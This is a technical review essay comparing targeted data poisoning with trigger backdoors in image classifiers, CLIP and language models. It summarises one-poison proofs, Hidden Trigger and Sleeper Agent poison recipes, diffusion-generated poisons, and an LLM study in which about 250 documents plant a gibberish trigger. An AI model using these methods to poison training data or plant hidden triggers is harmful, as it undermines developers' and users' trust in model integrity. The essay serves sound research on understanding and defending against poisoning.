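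A simple case shows why harm should grow with both the poison budget and the complexity of the class. Suppose the data contain 20 rare breeds, each making up 0.5% of the examples, and nothing about one breed helps to label another. A learner can then only get each breed right by relying on its few examples. An attacker who controls 0.5% of the data can replace all the examples of any one breed with mislabelled ones, leaving the learner no correct evidence about it. The attacker can therefore choose a target from any of the 20 breeds, which together make up 10% of all inputs. With 40 such breeds the share would be 20%, but only a class complex enough to label 40 breeds independently can learn them all.

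Other work varies the assumptions. Gao and colleagues report that Blum, Hanneke and others (2021) let the attacker add any number of correctly labeled examples, and proved that learning is still possible in some cases and impossible in others. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) studies the error rates that a learner can achieve with unlimited computing power.

Gao and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that models that "memorize" their data may be easier to attack. That fits the spare-capacity view, but they did not measure memorization. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard remedies for overfitting, also did not help against the attacks.

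The sampling method would also stop a backdoor, because a sample without poisons contains no trigger to learn. Both attacks depend on a learner whose answers on some inputs can be determined by a few examples. A learner that ignored such small groups of examples would resist both attacks but would also fail on the rare breeds.

### One poison that yields a rule

Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisons allows for the learner choosing the worst of the classifiers that fit the data. An attacker who knows how the learner chooses can succeed with far fewer poisons. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poison can be enough, even if the attacker knows none of the training examples. The attacker does need to know the number of examples n, the largest length R of any input (treated as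 a list of numbers), the range −B to B of the model's outputs, and the settings of the training algorithm.

The attacker picks a random direction and places one poison, p, at distance r from the origin in that direction, with the label "dog". To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of p to any input. For a linear classifier, which answers "dog" when f · x ≥ 0, training minimizes

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(f · x))

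Here y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes every example the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. C sets the balance between them.

The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that training ended with f · p below 1, so that the poison still incurred a penalty. We can then add up the forces on the weights along the direction of p:

- The poison pushes f towards p with a strength of Cr².
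- The clean examples can push back with a strength of at most CnτRr. Here τ is an upper limit on the cosine between p and any clean example, ignoring its sign.
- The penalty on large weights pushes back with a strength of less than 1.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at a right angle to every clean example, so τ is small. The poison's push grows with r², while the clean examples' resistance grows only with r, so the poison wins if r is large enough. The exact condition is

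r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

But if the poisoned examples have the stronger effect on f, changing f would lower the loss, so training hadn't finished. The finished classifier must therefore have f · p ≥ 1. Adding Bp to an input raises its score by at least B, and since no clean input scores below −B, every triggered input is classified as a dog.

The condition on r can be hard to meet. With 1,000 images of 3,072 values each (the size of CIFAR-10 images), a random direction almost certainly satisfies τ = 0.1. If R and C are both 1, the poison must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean image. In an empty direction, τ is zero and r only has to exceed 1/√C. Peinemann and colleagues prove that in that case a linear classifier trained with the poison makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as one trained without it.

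In the two-pixel example with C = 1, the attacker could use a single poison at (0, 2), labelled "dog". Training would give the corner pixel a weight of 0.5, just enough to bring the poison's score to 1. At test time, setting the corner pixel to anything above 10 would then make the model classify every cat as a dog, including the one at −5.

The result extends to ReLU networks of any depth, provided that their layers have no constant terms (biases). A ReLU network sets negative activations to zero in its hidden layers. The first part of the proof shows that the poison's activations remain sufficiently distinct from those of the clean examples as they pass through the layers, so the clean examples can't stop the network from learning the poison's label. The second part uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and likewise for any positive multiple α:

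f(x + αp) = α f(p + x/α)

When α is large, x/α is tiny, so the network treats the triggered photograph as a scaled-up copy of the poison with a slight disturbance. If its output doesn't change too abruptly near p, the network gives the photograph the poison's label.

So one memorized example can yield a rule that covers every input. If the direction is random, a clean linear classifier would put the poison in the wrong class about half the time. When it does, the poison's memorization score is 1, the same as for a clearly mislabelled cat. In the network, the rule works by the same local generalization as feature collision. The attacker moves every test input close to the poison, at least in direction, whereas feature collision moves a poison next to the target.

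Peinemann and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a single poison can make linear classifiers and ReLU networks give the attacker's label to every triggered test input, sometimes with a modest drop in clean accuracy. The tasks included detecting spam, telling odd digits from even ones, and telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. The poison could often be much shorter than the theory requires, and for CIFAR-10 it was no longer than the longest clean image.

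However, the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so a triggered input was at least three times as long as any clean image and very different from a photograph with a small white square in one corner. Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection. Their proof for networks also requires very wide layers, and they consider it most relevant to networks whose weights barely change during training.

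### Which way to point the trigger

Most real data don't leave any direction completely empty, but they are sparser in some directions than in others. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on how well a poisoned model does on clean and triggered inputs when the attacker adds the same trigger to a share of the training data. For a trigger of a given length, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest.

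Where triggered and clean cats overlap, their training labels conflict, and an ideal model would predict the more common label. If 1% of the data are poisons, it would predict "dog" wherever triggered inputs are more than 99 times as concentrated as clean cats. The shortest trigger that reaches this ratio shifts the poisons in a direction where clean data quickly become scarce. A longer trigger makes the attack more effective and does less harm to clean accuracy because it moves the poisons further from the clean data.

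According to Peinemann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that the best trigger direction for bell-shaped data is the one with the least variance. If the clean data lie entirely within a subspace, a trigger that points out of it can be arbitrarily short. This is Manoj and Blum's empty direction, the extreme case in which the variance is zero. Wang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether the class has spare capacity with a trade-off among the trigger's length, the share of poisoned data and the damage to clean accuracy.

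Wang and colleagues' guarantee is weak when poisons are a very small fraction of the training data. Their bound on errors for triggered inputs includes the model's overall risk divided by ρ. With one poison among 50,000 examples, this multiplies the risk by 50,000 and usually makes the bound useless. The attack may still work, as the single-poison proof shows, but that proof uses details of the training algorithm that the general bound leaves out.

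### What capacity leaves open

Memorization capacity determines which combinations of labels a class can fit, but not which of its classifiers training will find, as another of Manoj and Blum's theorems shows. Suppose the learner of a linear classifier limits the length of its weight vector to 1/γ, where γ is the largest margin that any weight vector achieves on the clean data. Suppose also that fitting an example means giving a dog a score of at least 1 or a cat a score of at most −1. If the trigger is no longer than γ and the training data contain enough poisons, the learner can't fit them all.

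In the two-pixel example, γ is 1. Fitting the clean dogs at 1 and cats at −1 takes a weight of 1 on the first pixel. That is all the weight the learner is allowed, so the corner pixel gets none, and a triggered cat at (−1, 1) still scores −1. An unrestricted linear classifier could exploit the empty direction, but this learner can't. Its training error would also stay above zero, which would be a sign that something was wrong.

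Deep networks can fit almost anything, and their VC dimension is so large that a bound based on it may require more poisoned examples than there are training images. Manoj and Blum note, in discussing their results on detecting backdoors, that arguments from VC dimension cannot explain why deep networks generalize. Their theorem on planting backdoors relies on the same kind of argument.

Experiments on real networks show that spare capacity does not guarantee that an attack works. Turner and colleagues' networks had room for the trigger whether or not the stamped images were correctly labelled, but when the labels were correct, using the trigger did little to reduce the training loss. The network trained on a single poisoned frog had ample capacity to classify the airplane as a frog, but training did not change how it classified the airplane. Spare capacity is not always necessary either,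 since Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron learns a trigger without room to store single examples.

Spare capacity is therefore necessary, at least for backdoors with no side effects, but its presence doesn't show whether a network has learned an exception or a rule. A large network has room for either, so telling them apart takes a held-out test like Khaddaj and colleagues'.

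## The case that the attacks differ only in how many inputs they cover

If targeted poisoning and trigger backdoors differ only in how many inputs they cover, an attacker should be able to turn one into the other by changing only which inputs the poisons target. Schwarzschild and colleagues take this view of the number of targets, though they still treat the altered test input as a real difference. Researchers have made such a conversion work with both of the main methods for making clean-label poisons, feature collision and gradient matching.

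### Colliding with stamped photographs

Feature collision alters a photograph of a dog until it has nearly the same internal features as the grey cat t. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, take some other cat photograph, paste a small coloured patch on it to get s̃, and aim for the features of s̃ instead. With a fixed limit on pixel changes, the two objectives are:

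- feature collision: minimize ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²
- hidden trigger: minimize ‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖²

The finished poison looks like a dog, has the label "dog" and shows no patch. The attacker reveals the patch only at test time.

One poison made this way is still close to a targeted attack. Saha and colleagues expect that it may fool the network only on the same cat photograph, with the patch in the same place. To get a backdoor, they optimize many poisons together. In each round, the algorithm

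1. draws random photographs from the source class (cats) and pastes the patch at a random place on each,
2. pairs every poison with a different stamped cat, preferring pairs that are already close in feature space, and
3. changes each poison slightly to bring its features closer to those of its partner.

The partners change in every round, so no poison can settle on the features of one particular cat.

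They tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using AlexNet, an older image network, with every layer frozen except the last. The training set had 800 clean images per class and 100 poisoned images. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture and could appear anywhere in it. The network correctly classified 98% of clean test images but only 44% of source-class images stamped with the patch. Because there were only two classes, the other 56% received the attacker's label. None of these test images were used to make the poisons.

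Saha and colleagues also ran the BadNets attack, with visible patches and wrong labels, on the same classes. With 50 poisons, accuracy on stamped images was 56% under BadNets and 61% under the hidden trigger. With 400 poisons, it was 22% and 21%. A network can learn to respond to a patch that appears in none of its training images almost as well as if the patch had been there, because the last layer receives only features, and the attacker has made these nearly the same whether or not the pixels show a patch.

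Like feature collision, the hidden-trigger attack becomes less effective when the victim retrains more layers. In a version of the attack that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on stamped images rose from 50% to 65% when the victim retrained the last three layers instead of one.

The attack succeeded less often when it had to cover more inputs. In a test with 20 classes and 400 poisons, it succeeded on 69% of stamped images when they all came from one source class, but on only 31% when they came from any class. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Saha and colleagues think that photographs from so many classes vary too much for a small set of poisons to represent them all.

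### Averaging the gradient

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, made the corresponding change to gradient matching. Let g be the gradient that the poisons have to imitate, and let s̃₁ to s̃ₖ be K stamped cats:

- gradient matching: g = ∇ℓ(t, "dog"; θ)
- Sleeper Agent: g = (1/K) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(s̃ᵢ, "dog"; θ)

In both attacks, the attacker then changes the poisons until their summed gradient aligns as closely as possible with g. With K = 1 and no patch, Sleeper Agent's formula for g is the same as gradient matching's.

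Sleeper Agent adds two refinements. It alters the dog photographs with the largest gradients, because these affect training most. It also retrains the attacker's own network on the poisoned data several times while preparing the poisons, so that they suit a network that has already learned from them. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and randomly placed patches, the two refinements together raised the success rate from 34% to 85%. Accuracy on clean images of the source class fell by less than one percentage point.

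The success rate fell with fewer poisons, to 72% with 250, 50% with 100 and 25% with 50. On ImageNet, where the attacker altered 0.05% of the training images, 44% of stamped images received the attacker's label. The poisons didn't have to come from the attacker's class. When Souri and colleagues drew them from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded on 42% of stamped images with 500 poisons and 67% with 1,500. *MetaPoison* had reported a similar result for a single target.

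The results for the four attacks are good evidence for the coverage view. Every result in the table below comes from a ResNet-18 that the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16. Geiping and colleagues measured the rates for one photograph. Souri and colleagues measured the rates for stamped photographs, in a comparison where Sleeper Agent did slightly worse than in their main test.

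| How the attacker makes the poisons | One chosen photograph | Stamped photographs from one class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colliding features | 1% | 4% |
| Matching gradients | 90% | 79% |

The method matters far more here than the number of inputs, which hardly matters. The columns define the success rate differently, but that can't account for a gap between 4% and 79%.

### Several photographs of one car

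There is also room between one photograph and a whole class. An attacker who wants to get a particular car past a camera doesn't know in advance which picture the camera will take. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore aim at one object from several angles. Their basic attack places a target at the centre of k poisons in feature space by minimizing

‖f(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ f(pⱼ)‖²

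summed over several substitute networks, with each term scaled by the size of the target's features. For N photographs of the same object, they replace f(t) with the average of the N photographs' features. In their words, they are then attacking "a distribution of instances" rather than one instance.

One experiment tested whether poisoning could make networks classify cars as frogs, using photographs that show each car from all sides in steps of three or four degrees. It included the 14 cars that clean networks recognized more than 90% of the time. When the victim retrained only the last layer, attacks aimed at five evenly spaced views succeeded on 49.6% of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than attacks aimed at a single view. When the victim retrained all the layers, the gain was 12 points. Every attack used five poisons, so the attacker needed only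 a few more photographs of the car to get the extra coverage.

By subtraction, poisoning aimed at a single view must have worked on roughly a third of the unseen views. Targeted poisoning can evidently affect inputs well beyond its target when they look enough like it.

The effect of a targeted attack doesn't always extend far beyond the target image. Schwarzschild and colleagues prepared attacks on one image and then tested the network on its mirror image. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and that of Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons, fell from 88% to 40%. But they had trained these networks without random flips, which would have taught them to treat mirror images alike, so the low success rates may be due as much to the networks as to the attacks.

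### One method, two objectives

A later paper, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), uses a single program for both attacks. Some photographs make much better poisons than others, and instead of searching for good ones, the attacker generates them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a classifier steers the picture towards "dog", and a much weaker push steers it towards producing a gradient that suits the attack. The attacker then refines the pictures with gradient matching or Sleeper Agent and keeps the best.

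The attacker switches between the attacks by changing only the gradient that the poisons should imitate, as when switching between gradient matching and Sleeper Agent. The generated pictures still looked like their classes. Before the final refinement, human annotators assigned 96.8% of them to the intended class, compared with 93% for natural CIFAR-10 images.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a pixel limit of 16.

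| Number of poisons | One photograph, gradient matching | One photograph, guided diffusion | Stamped photographs, Sleeper Agent | Stamped photographs, guided diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0% | 30% | 13% | 35% |
| 50 | 20% | 70% | 29% | 48% |

Better starting pictures help both attacks, as we'd expect if they share a mechanism for changing the weights. But a backdoor doesn't need far more poison than a targeted attack, as it should if it were simply a targeted attack repeated over many inputs. With 25 poisons, ordinary gradient matching never changed the label of its one target, while Sleeper Agent changed the label of about one stamped photograph in eight. The targeted rates move in steps of ten points and probably rest on few attempts, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ordering.

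### How far the success rates hold

All these figures depend on how the victim trains the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed the conditions. They scored each attempt on one test photograph, which carries the patch if the attack is a backdoor, so the success rates for both kinds of attack are on the same scale.

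| Attack | Close to original conditions | With ordinary training practices | Standard test, last layer only | Standard test, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision (one target) | 92% | 51% | 22% | 1% |
| Convex Polytope (one target) | 88% | 12% | 33% | 1% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 10% | 3% |

"Ordinary training practices" means rescaling the pixel values, randomly cropping and flipping the images, and training with stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for image networks. For Convex Polytope, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of the appendix's 12%. The standard tests use a pixel limit of 8. In the last-layer test, the attacker knows the network that computes the features and supplies 25 of the 2,500 training images.

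The backdoors did no better than the targeted attacks. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor fell from 86% to 1%, probably because cropping and flipping move the stamp out of the corner, as they had found. When a ResNet-18 replaced the AlexNet variants, feature collision also fell from 92% to 4%, and the hidden trigger from 69% to 18%. Attacks that make their poisons in the same way, as these two do, thus tend to fail in the same way. Gradient matching still succeeded 26% of the time in the from-scratch test.

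### Does a shared recipe leave the same thing in the network?

The evidence so far concerns how attackers make poisons, and making them by the same method doesn't show that the network stores the results in the same way. In ordinary training, a network trained with one algorithm and one loss both memorizes a mislabelled cat and learns what dogs look like. What it learns depends on the data as well as the method, and averaging over stamped photographs changes the data in an important way.

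To see why, split the gradient of each stamped cat into a part c that all stamped cats share and a part dᵢ that belongs to that photograph alone. The average that Sleeper Agent imitates is then

c + (1/K) Σᵢ dᵢ

If the individual parts dᵢ have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the average of K of them is shorter than each one by a factor of √K. Suppose the shared part c has length 1 and each dᵢ has length 3. With one photograph, the individual part is three times as long as the shared part, so the poisons mostly match what is peculiar to that photograph. With 900 photographs, the average of the individual parts has length 3/30, or 0.1, so the poisons match almost only the shared part. The gradients of stamped cats the attacker has never seen also contain the shared part, so training on the poisons should change the network's answer on those cats too.

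Real gradients won't split so neatly. For instance, some of the shared part comes from the photographs all being cats, and thousands of correctly labelled cats in the training data counteract it. The argument still implies that averaging should help when the inputs share something that the rest of the data doesn't counteract, and that it should do little for unrelated photographs.

The experiments by Geiping and colleagues with several targets support this. When they targeted 16 photographs at once, chosen at random from one class, and poisoned 4% of the training data, the attack succeeded on 18% of the targets, or about three photographs. Sleeper Agent without its refinements used a quarter as much poison and succeeded on 34% of stamped photographs, which would be about 340 in a CIFAR-10 test class of 1,000. Giving each target its own share of poison doesn't help much either. Attacks on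 one target with 1% of the data poisoned succeeded 90% of the time, but with four targets and 4% poisoned, the success rate per target was only 65%. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to limited "synergy" between images that share nothing but their class.

The number of inputs explains rather little by itself. Four unrelated photographs are harder to attack than one, but using five views of the same car makes the attack work better on further views. Sleeper Agent's success rate also rose from 19% to 34% when the patch appeared at random places instead of always in one corner. If the poisons had to deal with each case separately, more variety should have made the task harder. Part of the gain could, however, come from randomly placed patches sometimes covering the object.

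Attacks on CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures, show that the same method can target a single image or create a backdoor. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and training makes an image's embedding similar to that of its caption. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) target a single image by adding copies of it to the training data with various captions about, for example, basketball. To create a backdoor, they change only the images, replacing the copies with different photographs that all carry the same patch. In a dataset of three million images, three poisoned examples were enough for a 40% success rate on a single image, while the backdoor reached 50% with about 300.

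After the backdoor attack, pairs of stamped images had an average embedding similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. The model therefore represented stamped images as alike even when they showed different things. This similarity partly follows from the attack's success, because images that match the same captions must have fairly similar embeddings.

Carlini and Terzis used the poisoned models to classify images in two ways, by comparing the images directly with captions and by training a separate linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. Targeted poisoning fooled either both classifiers or neither, but the backdoor sometimes fooled only the caption comparison. Carlini and Terzis don't explain this less expected difference, but it suggests that the two attacks can change the embeddings differently even when they are carried out in almost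 the same way.

Defences against the guided-diffusion poisons give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. One defence, spectral signatures, removes training images that stand out along a common direction in feature space. With 50 poisons, it lowered the backdoor's success rate from 48% to 16%, but targeted poisoning's only from 70% to 50%. Backdoor poisons would be easier to find this way if they all pushed the network towards one shared feature. However, blending pairs of training images lowered both success rates by similar proportions, to 24% for the backdoor and 40% for targeted poisoning.

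A defender of the coverage view could accept all this and reply that there is still no sharp line. Views of one car have more in common than random cars do, and stamped cats have more in common than stamped images from 20 classes. An attacker can move along this scale without changing methods. That seems right, but the scale measures how much the inputs have in common, which is only loosely related to how many there are. It also connects the two differences that Schwarzschild and colleagues treat separately. Photographs of unrelated things have little in common until somebody adds a patch to them, so such wide coverage is feasible because the attacker can alter test inputs.

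## Measurements that could tell an exception from a rule

A high success rate is weak evidence about what a network has learned, because an attack can succeed nearly every time with either a memorized exception or a learned rule. Other measurements should separate the two better: whether success depends on the target or on the pattern, how many poisons the attack needs, how early the network learns the behaviour, and what removes it. Most researchers have measured only one of the two attacks, so many of the comparisons below use results from different models and datasets.

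### Hard targets and good triggers

If targeted poisoning plants an exception for one photograph, how well it works should vary with the photograph chosen. A backdoor's success should instead depend on its trigger pattern, and hardly at all on which photograph carries it, if the model has learned a rule about that pattern.

Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 to find out what makes a target easy or hard. They rank targets by a score they call ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, which requires only networks trained on clean data. They train M networks from different random weights for N passes through the data, and after every pass they check whether each network classifies the photograph correctly:

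EPA = number of correct answers / (M × N)

With 100 networks and 40 passes, the networks classify each photograph 4,000 times. An airplane that every network recognizes from the first pass onwards has an EPA of 1. An airplane that every network recognizes only in the second half of training has an EPA of 0.5, and so does one that half of the networks always recognize and the other half never do.

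Xu and colleagues took the 50 test photographs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. They tried to make networks misclassify each photograph as each of the nine other classes, altering 1% of the training data and training eight networks per attack. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified targets and 94% on the least consistently classified. The most consistently classified targets were also harder to attack in the other classes. One car with an EPA of 0.999 received the attacker's label in 22% of runs, while another with an EPA of 0.03 received it in 99%.

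Part of the gap is trivial, because a clean network may already give a low-EPA photograph the attacker's label, and the attack then counts as a success even if the poison has no effect. Xu and colleagues found this in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and label. They excluded these from a later analysis but apparently not from this one. Even if all 1,135 involved low-EPA targets, they would make up only a quarter of that group, and excluding them would lower a 94% success rate to about 92%.

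Targets that a finished network classifies with similar confidence can differ in how vulnerable they are. In attacks meant to make networks classify airplanes as birds, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that clean networks classified with over 99.8% confidence at the end of training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.996, and about 90% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.925, which clean networks had classified less consistently during training.

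Poisoning more of the data only partly makes up for a hard target. In a smaller test with ten targets of each kind, the attack succeeded on the hardest targets 64% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 73% of the time with 5%. On the easiest targets, poisoning 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate, so an attacker may need 50 poisons for one photograph and 2,500 for another to succeed about as often.

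Comparing the two extremes makes EPA look more informative than it is. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, EPA's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, so EPA accounted for about 26%. One likely reason for the weak result with gradient matching is that many attacks succeed in every run, which leaves no differences in success among them for EPA to explain. In a separate set of 900 attacks on airplanes, 59% worked in all eight runs.

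On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images in each, attack success still varied a great deal between targets, but EPA failed to predict which would be easier to attack. With one attacker-chosen label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA targets, 84% of middling ones and 25% of low-EPA ones, so the least consistently classified targets were the hardest to attack. The order was the same with a second label. Xu and colleagues blame underfitting. They think the networks' predictions during training were too noisy to be informative because there were so few images per class.

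The success rate also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For ships, it was 67% for the hardest label and 93% for the easiest. To predict this difference, Xu and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, then find the shortest single step in the weights against that gradient that changes a clean network's answer. In eight of the ten classes, this distance was shorter for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest. How far the weights have to move seems to explain some of the difficulty, and that distance is determined by the clean network before the attack begins.

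We would expect all of this if the attack changes the answer on one particular input. But Xu and colleagues did not run the same test on backdoors because, they write, the difficulty of a backdoor depends largely on the choice of trigger and not on the target sample.

Other experiments also suggest that the choice of trigger affects how well a backdoor works. In Carlini and Terzis' attacks on the image-and-caption model CLIP, a patch 2 pixels wide failed, one 4 pixels wide began to work, and one 16 pixels wide worked better still. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) compared six backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. Four worked on at least 97% of test images, a faint wave pattern worked on 62%, and the label-consistent stamp worked on 54%. The two weaker attacks were also the only ones that kept the correct labels, so the trigger patterns may not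 explain the whole difference.

It is much less clear whether the photograph under the trigger matters. A direct test would sort ordinary test photographs by EPA, stamp them all with the trigger, and compare the success rates, but nobody seems to have done this. If a trigger works on 99% of photographs, the rates can hardly differ. They might well differ for a weaker trigger, since any change to a photograph is more likely to push it across the decision boundary if it starts nearby. If they did, EPA would measure how hard it is to change a network's answer on an input, and a strong dependence on the target would not prove that the network had stored an exception.

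### How many poisons

Memorizing a single exception should take only a few poisoned examples. Learning a rule should take more, because the network needs enough varied examples to separate the trigger from everything else in the pictures, but the rule should then cover any number of new inputs without more poisoned examples. If a backdoor were just targeted poisoning repeated for many inputs, the number of poisoned examples needed should keep growing with the number of inputs.

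CLIP provides the fairest comparison, because Carlini and Terzis used both attacks on the same kind of model trained on the same data. For similar success rates, the backdoor took about 300 poisoned examples and the attack on a single photograph took only three. Both attacks use wrong captions, and both put exactly what appears in the test into the training data, either the photograph itself or the patch. The backdoor needs about a hundred times as many poisoned examples as one exception, but it works on practically every photograph instead of one. A collection of separate exceptions would need far more examples to do that.

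The backdoor probably needs more poisoned photographs because the model has to isolate the patch. Copies of one photograph share every pixel, while the stamped photographs share only a patch that fills about 0.5% of the picture. Carlini and Terzis measured how much more similar the model's embeddings were for two stamped photographs than for two ordinary ones, on a scale roughly in standard deviations. With 75 stamped photographs, the difference was 2.5 when the patch was always in the top left corner and almost zero when it was placed randomly. Beyond about 300 photographs, random placement worked far better than the fixed corner. Storing each stamped photograph separately would not explain this reversal.

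Even the attack on one photograph needs some variety in its captions. CLIP can fit a false pair by changing its representation of either the image or the caption, and only a change to the image's representation helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the same photograph with many different captions, so that the simplest way to fit all the pairs was to change how CLIP represented the photograph.

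The gap between the two attack budgets is much smaller in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), a later study of defences for CLIP, which lets attackers poison up to 0.05% of the data for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for a backdoor. These limits were chosen to test a defence and are not estimates of the minimum each attack needs.

The hundredfold gap disappears when the attacker must use clean labels and can't put the target in the training data. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching and its backdoor version, Sleeper Agent, had broadly similar success rates with the same number of poisons. Targeted poisoning needs few poisons when the attacker can submit the target itself with a wrong label. Otherwise, the attacker has to create the exception using other images, and Xu and colleagues found that the number needed can differ fiftyfold between an easy and a hard target.

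Researchers have also asked whether the number of poisoned documents must grow with the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

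Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger was tested after passages that the models had not trained on, so the models had learned something that carried over to new contexts. In a second backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, a similar-looking but different trigger had little effect, so the learned rule was specific to its trigger.

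Carlini and Terzis had seen the same pattern in CLIP. A backdoor with 300 stamped photographs worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and three million images. With 75, it held up until the dataset reached about a million images and then weakened. Model size mattered more. The backdoor never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked on some with five million, and worked every time on models with 30 million. This fits the spare-capacity view, although larger models are also better at recognizing patterns in general.

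A near-constant number of poisons, regardless of the amount of clean data, may not be enough to distinguish a rule from an exception. Manoj and Blum's bound for backdoors does not depend on the amount of clean data, which is consistent with a rule, but exceptions may behave the same way. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching worked almost as often on ImageNet with about 640 poisons as on CIFAR-10 with 500, although ImageNet has over 20 times as many training images. This comparison is rough because ImageNet's photographs are much larger, which gives the attacker more pixels to work with.

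Attacks on CLIP, however, hint that an exception gets harder to plant as the training data grow. Three copies of a photograph gave a 40% success rate in a dataset of three million images, but 15 copies gave only 20% in a dataset of 15 million. Carlini and Terzis comment that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison, even though the attacker used five times as many copies and succeeded half as often. But the two datasets also contain different pictures and captions, and the success rates come from only 32 models. Souly and colleagues tested no attack on a single prompt, so their experiments can't settle the question.

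### When the network learns it

Networks usually learn patterns shared by many training examples before they fit unusual ones, and they tend to fit randomly mislabelled images late. If a network learns a trigger as a rule, it should therefore do so early in training, whereas it should fit poisons late if it treats them as exceptions.

Li, Koren and colleagues tracked the training loss for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the training images poisoned. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was almost zero after two passes. The loss on poisoned images also tended to fall faster for attacks with higher success rates, and for BadNets it fell faster when the attacker poisoned more images.

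The trigger may look easy to learn in this experiment because 10% of the training images were poisoned, which is a large share. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 5,000 stamped images with the same label and the same obvious pattern amount to an extra class that any network would learn quickly.

The difference in speed is also hard to use in practice. When Li, Koren and colleagues trained a network normally for 20 passes and picked the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 26% of these were poisoned, because by then the network had fitted many clean images just as well. They could separate the two groups only when they changed the training so that whenever the loss on an image fell below 0.5, the algorithm reversed the gradient to push it back up. This held most clean images near 0.5, while the poisoned images still dropped below it. Every image in the lowest 1% was then poisoned.

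Later results mostly agree, except for BadNets, the simplest trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found that networks usually fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, and more so at higher poisoning rates. For BadNets, however, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean images than on BadNets images early in training. Yet in *BackdoorBench*'s BadNets runs, the trigger's success rate on test images was much higher than the network's accuracy on clean test images. The loss on poisoned images is evidently an unreliable guide to when the backdoor starts to work.

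Souly and colleagues measured when language models began to write gibberish after the trigger, and found that models of different sizes began at similar stages of training. At any given stage, a large and a small model had read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, so the timing seems to depend on how many poisoned documents the model has seen. With the language-switching backdoor, the model needed to see more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates from poisoned data, however many poisoned examples contribute to each one.

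There is much less data on targeted poisoning. One of the nine attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues followed was feature collision, and the network fitted its poisons more slowly than most of the stamped images, though still faster than clean images. This is weak evidence. Feature-collision poisons have plausible labels, so a network could fit them just by learning to recognize dogs. The loss on the poison also doesn't show when the grey cat changes class. Li, Koren and colleagues also treated the attack as a backdoor, reporting an 88.5% success rate on a whole set of test images.

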